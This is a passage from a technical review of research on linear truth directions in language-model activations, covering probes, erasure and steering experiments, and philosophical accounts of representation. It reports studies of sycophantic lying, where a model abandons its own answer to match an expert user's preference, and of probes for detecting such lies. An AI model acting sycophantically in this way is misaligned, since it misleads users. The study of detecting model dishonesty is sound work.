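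They added two kinds of lying. For the sycophantic set, the model first answered a science or mathematics question by itself. It then received the question again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. The second reply counts as a lie if the model switched from its first answer to the user's, and as honest if the user preferred the model's first answer. The reply agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish lies from honest replies.

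In the expectation-inverted set, true and false statements follow a request to "pretend you're a dishonest person". Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies because true statements violate what the user expects after that request.

For Llama 3.3 70B, they found:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | The same set | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five truth types | The other truth types | Generally high |
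| One of the five truth types | The two kinds of lying | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | About as good as the best single probe |

Good transfer among the five truth types is evidence that their directions share a common part, because each probe was tested on a type it had not seen. Some of that common part may be a confound. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the false statements for four of the types partly by adding "not" to true ones, so "not" is more common in the false statements of all four. In the ethical set, both possible verdicts are about whether something is wrong, and a true verdict can contain "not", so transfer to and from that set suggests that the probes use more than this word.

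The score of 0.28 would be 0.72 if the labels followed literal truth. A probe trained to treat true statements as lies has partly learned to score false statements higher than true ones.

In the sycophancy result, the model may have changed its answers because it was persuaded, since an expert's opinion is evidence. A truth probe would then be right not to flag the new answers. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and it did so more often when it had been unsure or wrong. But Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, where persuasion seems less likely.

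### What joint training proves

Ying and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single dataset fails to find it. Training on all the datasets together finds a vector that works on each of them, but such a vector can exist even when the datasets have nothing in common.

Suppose ten datasets have perpendicular directions of equal length, so the directions share no common part g. Each direction separates the true and false statements of its own dataset almost perfectly, by eight standard deviations. The average of the ten directions separates every dataset by 8/√10, or about 2.5, standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.96. On an eleventh dataset, whose direction is perpendicular to the other ten, the average has an AUROC of 0.5. If g instead made up half the squared length of all eleven directions, the average of the first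 ten would have an AUROC above 0.99 on the eleventh dataset.

High scores on the training datasets are therefore consistent with either one common direction or a combination of separate ones. Testing on a dataset left out of training can separate these possibilities. Liu and colleagues ran this test and found that much of the performance carried over. Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, and found large drops in performance for every task. The two results don't directly conflict, because the studies used different false statements and differed in the number and variety of their training sets. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every set, including both kinds of lying, so it was not tested on a left-out dataset. They acknowledge that general directions might be combinations of specific ones.

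Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on all seven tasks worked about as well as training seven probes and adding up their vectors. They take this as further evidence for separate directions, reasoning that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another when added. But the sum could also work if the directions overlap because they share g, since they would then reinforce one another. Adding *K* of them multiplies g by *K*, while their perpendicular task-specific parts grow only by a factor of √*K*.

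In a stronger test, they searched all weighted combinations of the other six tasks' vectors for the best probe for each task. None matched a probe trained on the task itself. So each task's direction has a part that the others lack, but the test doesn't measure how large the common part is.

The expectation-inverted labels give a more basic reason to doubt that the joint vector is a truth direction. In the ordinary sets, the prompt asks for a fact, so the true statements are also the ones that comply with the prompt. The difference is again 2t + 2c, where *t* stands for truth and *c* for compliance. In the inverted set, the statements labelled honest are false but comply with the prompt, so the difference is −2t + 2c. On this simple account, a vector that ranks both sets correctly has to be more sensitive to compliance than to truth. Adding the two differences with equal weight gives 4c,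 which has no truth component.

Von Klinski and colleagues count requested false answers as lies. No direction can fit both this labeling and one that groups such answers with true statements, so researchers have to decide which labeling to use before asking whether one direction serves all datasets.

### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality by deleting some and seeing what was left. Their first method, stratified INLP, builds on iterative nullspace projection. It trains a probe, removes the component of every activation along the probe's vector *v* (scaled to length 1),

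h′ = h − (h·v)v

and trains a new probe on what remains. Each new vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones.

They first did this with all domains together and extracted five general directions. The first had an accuracy between 0.85 (on logical statements) and 1.00 (on a test involving insider trading). They then removed three directions for the fictional, logical, empirical and definitional types, then six for all of these except the logical type. Finally, they extracted four directions for each domain separately, which were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

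The result shows that a vector can separate true from false statements in one domain and be useless in others, even when ordinary training on that domain would have found a more general vector. It doesn't show that the model has five separate general representations of truth. Logistic regression tilts its vector away from noisy directions, so removing that vector usually leaves part of the difference between the true and false averages, which the next probe can pick up.

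The second method, LEACE, avoids this. It changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can predict the labels of one chosen domain. Ying and colleagues used it to erase one domain, then retrained probes on the others. These probes still classified their own domains perfectly but performed at chance on the erased one. They transferred well to some of the remaining domains but not to others.

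Part of this pattern would appear even with a single general direction. Suppose three domains have the directions g + a, g + b and g + c, where all four components are perpendicular and of length 1. Deleting the direction g + a from the activations turns the second domain's direction into

½g − ½a + b

This vector scores zero on the first domain, because its g and a parts cancel there, but it still contains g and so transfers to the third. A probe can therefore fail on one domain and work on another without having found a direction of "intermediate generality". In this symmetrical example, though, every domain that had not been erased would lose the same amount. The uneven losses that Ying and colleagues found are better evidence that some types of truth share more with each other than with the rest.

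### Base and chat models

Post-training seems to change how much different types of truth share a direction. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four truth types other than ethics and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. The directions were also less similar to each other in the chat models.

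They suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the evidence is at most suggestive. In the Qwen models, the change appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the size of the probe's weights, so it depends partly on how one fits the probe. A growing compliance component could also produce the same drop without any change in how the model represents truth.

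### Why a shared direction might arise

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why a model might develop a truth direction that is partly shared across datasets in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, detecting one helps a model predict the next.

They demonstrate this with artificial texts of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes gains by working out which kind of text it is reading. When there are many possible attributes, the gain in predicting the last token is

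H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit when half the texts are false and only 0.08 when 1% are, but even the smaller gain was enough. With 1% false texts, a one-layer model memorised the attributes within about 1,000 training batches, and a truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

The direction arises because the model uses the subject to retrieve the correct attribute, then subtracts the attribute given in the statement. The resulting vector is short if the two attributes match, because they largely cancel, and longer if they differ. Layer normalisation then rescales the whole activation to a standard length, which enlarges everything else in the activation more when this vector is short. This turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

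A set of labelled news articles gives some indirect support for the premise. Two event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. The support is indirect because that label marks an event the article presents as not having happened, not a false claim. A test on Llama 3 8B gives more direct evidence. The model gave the correct ending of a third sentence about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

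Ravfogel and colleagues have mostly not tested the theory's implications for new kinds of false statements. A direction should transfer between two kinds to the extent that they appear together in text, or that the model detects them by the same comparison. Wrong capitals and wrong birthplaces are good candidates for such transfer. An isolated calculation error predicts little about the next sentence, and flattery of an expert has little to do with wrong capitals, so weak transfer to mathematics and sycophancy would be unsurprising.

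Fictional statements that match their story should look true, because the language model recalls the same attribute it reads. This fits the good transfer between fictional and empirical truth, and it counts against treating fictional statements as having no truth value for the language model. A misconception repeated often enough should also look true. The toy model gives no clear prediction for invented names, because the language model has no recalled attribute to compare with the one it reads.

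It is also unclear whether the comparison gives the same direction for different relations. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences, but they trained each model on a single relation, such as where a person works, and left testing transfer between relations to future work. They also chose the false attributes at random, whereas real falsehoods are usually plausible.

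### Text unlike the training data

If a truth direction depends on recall, it should weaken when odd wording makes recall harder. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order used by the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They measured how unusual each altered dataset was by its perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a model.

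Probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. Their performance fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order raised the statements' perplexity. The same pattern appeared in ten models and on three other datasets. It was just as strong on exam questions that the model could answer correctly in their original form.

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so a drop means that even a direction fitted to the altered text did worse, not that a direction failed to transfer. If a dataset's own best direction works poorly, a direction shared across datasets will too. The model also got worse at answering whether the statements were true, which suggests that the drop arises partly because the model fails to recognise the fact, and not only because the probe fails to detect it.

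Perplexity doesn't explain every loss, because translation hurt the probes without making the text measurably less predictable. Translation errors may have changed some of the facts. Negation caused no loss, which Haller and colleagues take as a sign that the model's representation is robust to it. But a probe retrained on negated statements could instead be using association in reverse, treating stronger association as evidence that a statement is false.

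### One axis in small models

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied the same question in 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini defined the truth axis as the direction along which the differences within pairs are largest, much as in the simpler alternative to CCS, and used labels only to decide which end is "true".

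For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROCs on new pairs were:

| Sentences | Single axis | Logistic-regression probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact, a set of mostly harder facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini infers that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less and when the facts are more varied. The first inference has very little support, because the 0.011 difference between the first two gaps is well within sampling error.

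The second inference has a different problem, which is that a logistic-regression probe is itself a single direction. The probe scored 0.841 on the mixed set, so one vector separated that set almost as well as another separated CounterFact alone. The failure came from the rule for choosing the vector, because the direction of largest difference in a mixture may belong mainly to one of its parts. In an earlier version of the experiment, a pooled axis had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for a single relation (which continent a place is in). That axis pointed partly against the axes for languages.

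The study's more useful result is that the axes for different relations are arranged similarly across models. Vicidomini fitted a separate axis to each of 33 relations, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer, and recorded the cosines between the axes. The pattern of cosines agreed to some extent in all 91 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.80 after correcting for noise and leaving out relations the models had barely learned. If the 33 axes were only noisy estimates of a single direction, we would not expect the same pattern in different models. So s_k seems to be systematic, at least in models of this size.

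Some of that structure may come from the false statements, because naming the wrong language is a different kind of error from naming the wrong manufacturer. The position of the probe also matters. Moving it from the answer word to the full stop after it changed the pooled axis so much that its old and new directions had a cosine of only 0.47, though the arrangement of the separate axes stayed largely the same.

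Like other joint training, training on the mixed set leaves doubt about whether one direction serves all datasets. The new pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA come from datasets the probe was trained on, and its vector might combine two directions that have little in common. Training on 32 of the relations and testing on the remaining one would be a better check, particularly if its false answers came from a different source.

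## What happens when the directions are added to the model

A probe can sort statements by a property that the model never uses. For example, the activations might record how obscure the names in a sentence are, while later layers ignore this when the model judges the sentence. Ranking and orientation cannot reveal this, because neither involves the model's output. To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers add a multiple of it to an activation while the model is running,

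h′ = h + αθ

and measure what changes. This is often called steering.

When α is small, adding αθ to the activation changes the output by about α(g·θ), where the gradient g measures how strongly the output responds to each number in the activation. The effect therefore depends on how well θ lines up with g, while how well θ ranks statements depends on how they are spread along it. Switching to a new foil adds μ⁻ − ν⁻ (the old foil's average minus the new one's) to the difference of means, so the effect changes by about α g·(μ⁻ − ν⁻). If the two foils differ only in something that has no influence on later layers, the direction rotates but the effect stays the same.

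That holds only if the researcher adds the vectors at their original lengths. In the two-axis example, contrasting true statements with invented-entity statements instead of ordinary falsehoods changes the direction from (2, 0) to (1, 2). If the output depends only on truth, the new vector has half the effect of the old one, or 45% if the researcher first scales both to the same length. Results therefore depend partly on the rule for choosing α, and the main studies use different rules.

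### Making false statements look true

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 two Spanish vocabulary statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a third for the model to label. They added a direction to the activations at the end of the third statement, over a range of layers. Their measure, the normalised indirect effect, is the fraction of the gap between false and true statements that the push closes, where each statement's score is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For true statements they subtracted the direction and measured the shift towards "FALSE" in the same way. None of the directions came from Spanish vocabulary. Each cell gives the effect on false statements, then on true ones:

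| Statements used for fitting | 13B, difference of means | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.95 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.67, 1.01 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.66, 1.03 | 0.54, 1.02 |
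| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.46 |

Adding negated city statements increased the difference-of-means effect in both models. In the terms of Bürger and colleagues, adding them changes the vector from 2t_G + 2t_P to 2t_G, which removes association. The test statements were all affirmative, so association agreed with truth and could have contributed to the effect. The effect grew without it, which suggests that the general truth term, t_G, accounts for most of it.

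The number comparisons are harder to explain. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the direction's effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising. A likely reason is that true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two datasets in this model, so pooling them cancels much of the difference and leaves a short vector. A short vector ranks statements as well as a long one but changes the output less when added to the model. In the larger model, the two datasets share a direction, and the effect hardly changed. But if the cancelled part represented only which number is larger, losing it should not have reduced the effect on Spanish words. Either that part also moved the model towards answering "TRUE", or the output changes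 more than proportionally with the vector's length.

The most important result for this report's question comes from the direction fitted to likely and unlikely text. Its training data contained no factual claims, yet it moved false statements 0.70 of the way to true in the smaller model and 0.68 of the way in the larger one, where it moved them further than the direction from affirmative cities did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and likelihood are closely correlated on the Spanish statements. A large effect on affirmative statements is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth, although this direction differs from most of the others in having a smaller effect on true statements (0.54 and 0.27).

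### Why logistic regression did worse

Adding the difference-of-means direction to the model had a larger effect than adding the logistic regression direction in 14 of the 16 comparisons that used true and false statements. The tilt that helps logistic regression separate statements also moves its direction away from the one that Marks and Tegmark argue represents truth in the model.

Their scaling rule probably widened the gap. They scaled each vector so that adding it raises the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. For the difference of means δ, the added vector is δ itself. For a logistic-regression vector w, it is the projection of δ onto w, whose length is |δ| times the cosine between w and δ, so the added vector is shorter when w points further away from δ. If only the component along δ affects the output, the effect falls with the square of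 the cosine, and a cosine of 0.41 would be enough to reduce 0.77 to 0.13.

### A test with a random ending

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad got nearly the opposite result, with the difference of means in last place. They cut each statement off before the words that settle its truth, as in "The city of Riga is in", and added or subtracted a direction at the last remaining token. They then measured how the log-probability changed for the correct ending, "Latvia", and for a random ending with the same number of tokens. The quantity they wanted was

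β₃ = (Δ_c⁺ − Δ_c⁻) − (Δ_r⁺ − Δ_r⁻)

where c is the correct ending, r the random one, and the signs show whether they added or subtracted the direction. A vector that shifts every ending equally gives zero. This is a useful control that Marks and Tegmark's measure lacks.

The normalised interaction effect is the absolute value of β₃ divided by the residual standard deviation. At the stronger of two doses, pooled over 48 combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

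| Direction | Contrast class | Effect (95% interval) | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | False | 0.155 (0.116–0.193) | 24 |
| Polarity-aware probe (TTPD) | False | 0.411 (0.332–0.491) | 40 |
| Last-token SVM, is-true | False and Neither | 0.334 (0.267–0.402) | 34 |
| Three-class multiple-instance probe, is-true | False and Neither | 0.439 (0.357–0.520) | 41 |

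The contrast class does not explain why the difference of means scored low. The polarity-aware probe had the same contrast class and scored more than twice as high, about the same as the three-class probe, whose contrast class included Neither statements.

The measure is a better candidate explanation, because the two studies normalise the effect very differently. In Marks and Tegmark's study, a value of 0.44 would mean 44% of the gap between false and true statements. Here it means 0.44 standard deviations, so a small but consistent change can score higher than a large but erratic one. Because the measure uses the absolute value, a direction that makes correct endings less likely also scores the same as one that makes them more likely by the same amount. The task is different too, and there is no obvious reason why a vector that represents "the claim just made is true" would make "Latvia"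 more likely before the model has completed the claim. But the polarity-aware probe was tested on the same task, so the task cannot explain why the difference of means did so much worse.

The amount added might explain why the difference of means had a weak effect. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added each direction in amounts of one or three standard deviations of its probe's scores. Their difference-of-means probe computes its scores with the covariance-weighted vector Σ⁻¹δ, but in their pseudocode the probe's direction is the plain difference δ. If they added δ, they scaled it using scores from a different vector. Tripling the amount more than doubled the effect of the difference of means, from 0.068 to 0.155, but raised the effects of the other three by only 25% to 32%. This is what we would expect if the smaller amount was too little for the difference of means and the other three were approaching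 a ceiling.

If the added vector was Σ⁻¹δ instead, 0.155 is little evidence about the plain difference of means. But the polarity-aware probe finds its truth vector by least squares, which also adjusts for covariance, so covariance weighting alone would not explain the gap. A fairer comparison would add each vector at a strength that disturbs the model by the same amount.

### The best direction to read and the best direction to add

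Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made this kind of comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used a series of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives strong covariance weighting, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means. They chose each dose so that the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences changed by the same small amount. The effect was the change in the log-probability margin between the true answer to a TruthfulQA question and the most likely false one.

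The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, but in the three models, adding their directions moved the margin only 21%, 25% and 64% as much as adding the difference of means did. The most effective directions to add were much closer to the difference of means, and none was clearly more effective.

The two-axis example with correlated noise shows why. Its best probe is proportional to (2, −1), although true statements and ordinary falsehoods don't differ in familiarity on average. Adding (2, −1) to the average false statement at (−1, 1) moves it to (1, 0), which is as true as the average true statement but less familiar. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), moves it to (1, 1), where the average true statement is.

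The general relationship, for an invertible Σ, is

Σ_h Σ⁻¹δ = cδ

where Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations, true and false together, and c is a positive number. The weighted vector is a filter for reading truth despite noise, and δ is the change in the activations that goes with truth.

Sadeghi and Becker checked this explanation by assuming that only the component of a push that lies along δ affects the answer. Directions near the best probes should then have 33% to 38% of the effect of the difference of means, which is roughly right for Llama and Qwen but too low for Gemma. Gemma was also the exception when they removed an instruction from the steering prompt so that the prompt matched the text used for probing. A direction close to the best probe then moved the margin 1.3 times as much as the difference of means, mainly because the difference of means had lost two-thirds of its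 effect. They fitted and tested every truth direction on TruthfulQA, so the advantage of the difference of means might not carry over to other false statements.

### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested directions of different generality on Llama 3.1 8B. They paired the correct answers to 1,024 factual questions with wrong answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

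log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

after adding each direction at layer 15. The 14 directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These are small effects. They multiply the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93.

The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (+0.10 and −0.11) and very small where it favoured the wrong one. The helpful directions made wrong answers less likely without making correct ones more likely. So they strengthened knowledge the model was already using but did not correct its mistakes.

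Ying and colleagues attribute the harm from the general direction to its training data, which included sycophantic lies as well as factual falsehoods. The questions tested only factual knowledge, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. If they are right, training a direction on more kinds of falsehood can make it better at detecting many kinds of lie but worse at improving factual answers. They also suggest that, if the general direction is just a combination of specific ones, perhaps only the specific ones affect the output.

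The fitting method is another possible cause. The probes used logistic regression, and a direction that separates many datasets at once may have to tilt far from the difference of means. Adding the difference of means from the same pooled data would show whether the mixture of lies or the tilt caused the harm.

### Changing only the foil

None of these experiments kept the true statements fixed and changed only the false ones. Marks and Tegmark came closest when they added negated statements about cities to the data used to fit the direction, but this changed the true statements too. There is much stronger evidence that the results depend on how the direction is fitted and how strongly it is added to the model than that they depend on which false statements are used.

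A direct test could contrast the same true city statements with ordinary falsehoods, then with false negations, then with statements about invented cities. It would add each difference of means to the model, scaled so that all of them have the same side effect on unrelated text. It should also include random vectors, because they can change answers too. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on questions the models had answered wrongly but could sometimes get right, 3% to 11% of the answers became correct. Random vectors with the same side effect corrected 6% to 9%.

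The test statements should include negations, because affirmative statements cannot distinguish truth from association. Adding a truth direction to "Paris is not in France" should push the model towards "TRUE". Adding an association direction should push it towards "FALSE", provided that later layers still combine association with the word "not". Negations would be especially useful for testing the direction from likely text. If that direction pushed affirmative and negated statements towards "TRUE" equally, its success on Spanish vocabulary could reflect a preference for answering "TRUE" regardless of the statement.

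## What a direction represents when its foil changes

Suppose the test showed that the direction fitted against invented cities differed in both orientation and effect from the one fitted against ordinary falsehoods. One of the two could be a bad measurement of truth, or they could represent different things. Philosophers of explanation face a similar choice when the same question seems to have two answers.

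### Why this rather than that

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*, argues that a why-question has three parts. In the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?", the topic is the fact that he ate it. The contrast class is a set of alternatives in which only the topic is true (unlike a probe's contrast class, it includes the topic). The relevance relation determines what sort of reason would count as an answer, such as a motive or an earlier event. If the question is why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, the answer may be that Eve offered him an apple. If it is why he ate the apple rather than refusing it, the answer has to be about his motives. The wording fits both questions, so which one the speaker means depends on the context.

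In *Making a Difference*, Lipton adds that the answer must cite a cause that made the difference between the fact and the foil. Eve's offer explains why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear only if she did not also offer him the pear. Lipton compares this requirement to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which we look for causes by comparing a case where something happens with a similar case where it doesn't.

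A truth direction represents what separates a set of true statements from the false statements they are contrasted with, so anything both sets have in common cancels out. Contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Japan" cancels familiarity, because both statements name familiar places, but the direction can still reflect the stronger association between Paris and France. If the false statement is about an invented city, the direction can reflect familiarity too.

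The analogy is limited because a direction is an estimate, not an explanation. *Contrastive Explanation* (Lipton, 1990) defends the view that to explain something is to give its cause. The difference of means adds up every average difference between the two sets, including sampling error, without picking out a cause, and nothing in its formula corresponds to the relevance relation. Lipton admits that real cases almost always contain several differences between fact and foil, and leaves open how an explanation should handle them. A direction is more like the comparison that Mill's method starts from than the conclusion it reaches.

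Lipton's account also suggests why someone might expect the direction to stay the same. For Lipton, the ideal comparison is between a case and the same case in a world where the fact did not hold. Nobody can observe that world, so people use a similar case as a surrogate. The ideal foil for "Paris is in France" would be the same sentence in a world where Paris was somewhere else, and "Paris is in Japan" is only a surrogate for it. If every foil is a surrogate for the same ideal, they should all give the same direction. If the direction rotates, at least one of them is a poor surrogate. On van Fraassen's account, however, a new contrast class makes a new question, so there is no reason to expect the same direction.

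### Three readings of a direction that moves

The *estimate reading* takes Lipton's side. The model has one truth feature t, and each foil F measures it imperfectly:

θ_F = t + c_F + e_F

where c_F contains the foil's confounds and e_F is sampling error.

The *contrast reading* follows van Fraassen's view. On this reading, the direction represents "true rather than this kind of untrue", and the different contrasts need not share an underlying truth feature.

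The *mixture reading* applies the spectrum hypothesis of Ying and colleagues to foils. The model has several truth features g₁, g₂ and so on, some broader than others, and the foil determines how much of each goes into the direction:

θ_F = w₁(F)g₁ + w₂(F)g₂ + …

The readings make different predictions:

| Test | Estimate reading | Contrast reading | Mixture reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean swap of one foil for another | The rotation shrinks as the researcher removes confounds and noise | The rotation remains | The rotation remains, but the directions for many foils span only a few dimensions |
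| Pooled foil | The direction approaches t and works on new kinds of foil | The direction works on the pooled foils, with no reason to work on new kinds | The direction works on new kinds that share features with the pool |
| Adding the difference between two foils' directions to the model | No effect on judgements of truth | Affects only answers that depend on the difference between the two kinds of untruth | Affects judgements of truth for some kinds of statement and not others |

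The estimate reading gives a definite rate of improvement for the pooled foil. If t and each foil's confound have length 1 and are all perpendicular, the pooled direction has a cosine similarity with t of

1/√(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of foils in equal shares, and sampling error is negligible. This is 0.71 for one foil, 0.89 for four and 0.97 for sixteen. A confound that all the foils share does not average out, however many there are.

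On the estimate reading, the vector added in the last row contains only confounds and noise, because the true statements cancel out. Later layers may still use a confound such as association to compute whether a statement is true, so this test must also include negated statements.

A clean swap cannot by itself decide between the estimate and contrast readings, because keeping the true statements fixed isolates the effect of the foil but also guarantees that the directions share something. For example, if the average activations for photographs of cats, dogs and chairs are all equally far apart, the directions for "cat rather than dog" and "cat rather than chair" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share the cats. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, the cat–dog direction also ranks cats above chairs with an AUROC of 0.92. The common part might represent being a cat,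 or some quirk of those particular cat photographs. Similarly, two directions fitted with the same true city statements may agree because of truth or because of a quirk of those statements.

Changing the topic as well as the foil would help distinguish these readings. The datasets of Dies and colleagues have true, false, fictional and invented-entity statements on three topics, which gives nine directions, one for each combination of topic and foil. The most informative comparisons are between directions that share neither, such as the direction separating true from false city statements and the one separating true from invented-entity medical statements. If the estimate reading is right, the cosine similarity of these pairs should be clearly above zero after correction for noise, and should rise as the researcher controls for familiarity. If the contrast reading is right, there is no reason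 to expect a similarity above zero for these pairs, although directions from different topics with the same kind of foil should still agree. If the mixture reading is right, some pairs should agree much more than others, and a few features should account for most of the nine directions.

The evidence supports different readings for different foils. Balancing affirmative with negated statements, or adding false answers that comply with an instruction, fixed much of the failure on those foils. The estimate reading predicts this improvement when the researcher has found the right confound. But its defenders can also attribute any remaining rotation to an undiscovered confound, which makes the reading hard to refute.

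Ying and colleagues provide suggestive evidence for the mixture reading. They used their transfer and erasure results to estimate how much truth-related structure each combination of domains shares. The largest estimates were for subspaces shared by three to six domains, rather than for one shared by all domains or those specific to a single domain. However, their method penalised the total amount of structure, which may favour shared subspaces because one can account for several domains at once. The domains also differ in their true statements, so the result does not isolate the effect of changing the foil.

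The contrast reading has a problem too, because a linear probe in thousands of dimensions can separate almost any two small sets of sentences. If a contrast were enough to give a direction its content, an arbitrary division of the sentences would also produce a representation, so something else has to determine which separations count. The philosophers Kitcher and Salmon raise a similar objection to van Fraassen. They argue that his theory needs constraints on explanation to avoid the conclusion that "anything goes", and that such constraints would commit him to an objective virtue of theories beyond fitting the observations, which he would not accept.

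### What the criteria for representation allow

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. They must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Each criterion has a test:

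- *Information:* a probe predicts the property well on new inputs.
- *Use:* an intervention makes all successful probes for the property less certain, while leaving probes for other properties nearly unchanged. The model's output should then get worse in a way that fits the property.
- *Misrepresentation:* when the model makes a mistake, moving the probes' predictions towards the correct label improves the output.

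None of these tests requires a single direction. Harding doubts that any one probe captures how the later layers read the information, and recommends training several and checking the intervention against all of them. Directions fitted against different foils could serve as these probes if each predicts the same labels well on the same task. Harding's criteria therefore allow the direction to rotate when the foil changes.

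The requirement to leave other properties alone is harder to meet. In the two-axis example, the direction fitted against invented-entity statements is (1, 2), which is mostly familiarity. Deleting this direction from the activations leaves a new linear probe unable to separate true statements from invented-entity ones at all. But a new probe can still separate true statements from ordinary falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.90, down from 0.92. If the model still judged ordinary statements almost as well as before, a researcher could wrongly conclude that it did not use information about truth, when the deletion had removed familiarity and left most of that information in place.

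Harding's criteria are relative to a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. Changing the foil illustrates the problem, because each new set of false statements changes the inputs and therefore the task. A model could meet the criteria separately for every foil without representing the same thing each time. A general claim that the model represents truth needs some condition that connects the tasks.

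Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose such a condition as part of an account of belief. They had earlier shown that probes failed on negated statements, and they wanted to specify what a better probe should find. Their four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires a probe to give mostly correct verdicts on statements about which the model should have true beliefs. A refitted probe can therefore point in a different direction and still meet this requirement, as long as its verdicts remain correct. It need not give verdicts on statements the model cannot assess. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that accuracy alone cannot identify belief, because on any usable dataset truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online. A new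 foil can separate some of these properties from truth, which makes it a useful test of accuracy.

*Coherence* requires a probe's verdicts to be logically consistent. If a probe indicates that the model strongly believes Paris is in France, it should also indicate that the model strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France. The same probe must therefore handle false negations and false conjunctions, and it should give paraphrases the same score. This is stricter than ranking, because a probe can rank every true statement above every false one and still give both a statement and its negation a probability above one half, if negation shifts all the scores upwards. Coherence requires stable scores across logically related foils, but it allows two separately fitted directions to differ.

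*Uniformity* comes closest to requiring a fixed direction. It requires the same way of decoding truth across subjects, and Herrmann and Levinstein specify that a direction whose sign flips with the subject counts as a different way of decoding. But only the decoder in use has to stay the same, so one vector that correctly classifies statements on every subject meets the criterion, even if a probe fitted to each subject separately would point in a different direction.

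They also call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because it is meant to make a representation useful to people studying the model. A theory that predicted where to look for the truth of each kind of sentence could restore uniformity without a single direction, for example by using later layers for conjunctions than for simple statements. Such a rule has to rely on things a researcher can know in advance, such as whether a sentence is a conjunction. A rule that used one direction for honest answers and another for sycophantic ones would not qualify, because the researcher would already need to know which answers were lies.

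*Use* requires the representation to guide the model as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood should change its advice, perhaps to the newspaper. Two different directions can both pass this test if they change the advice in the same way. The test is hard to apply generally because the output depends on goals as well as beliefs, and a model trying to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs.

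Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by what the activations encode, not by whether the model uses it. Their general direction failed to improve factual answers, so it may meet the accuracy criterion but not the use criterion.

### When a new foil changes the question

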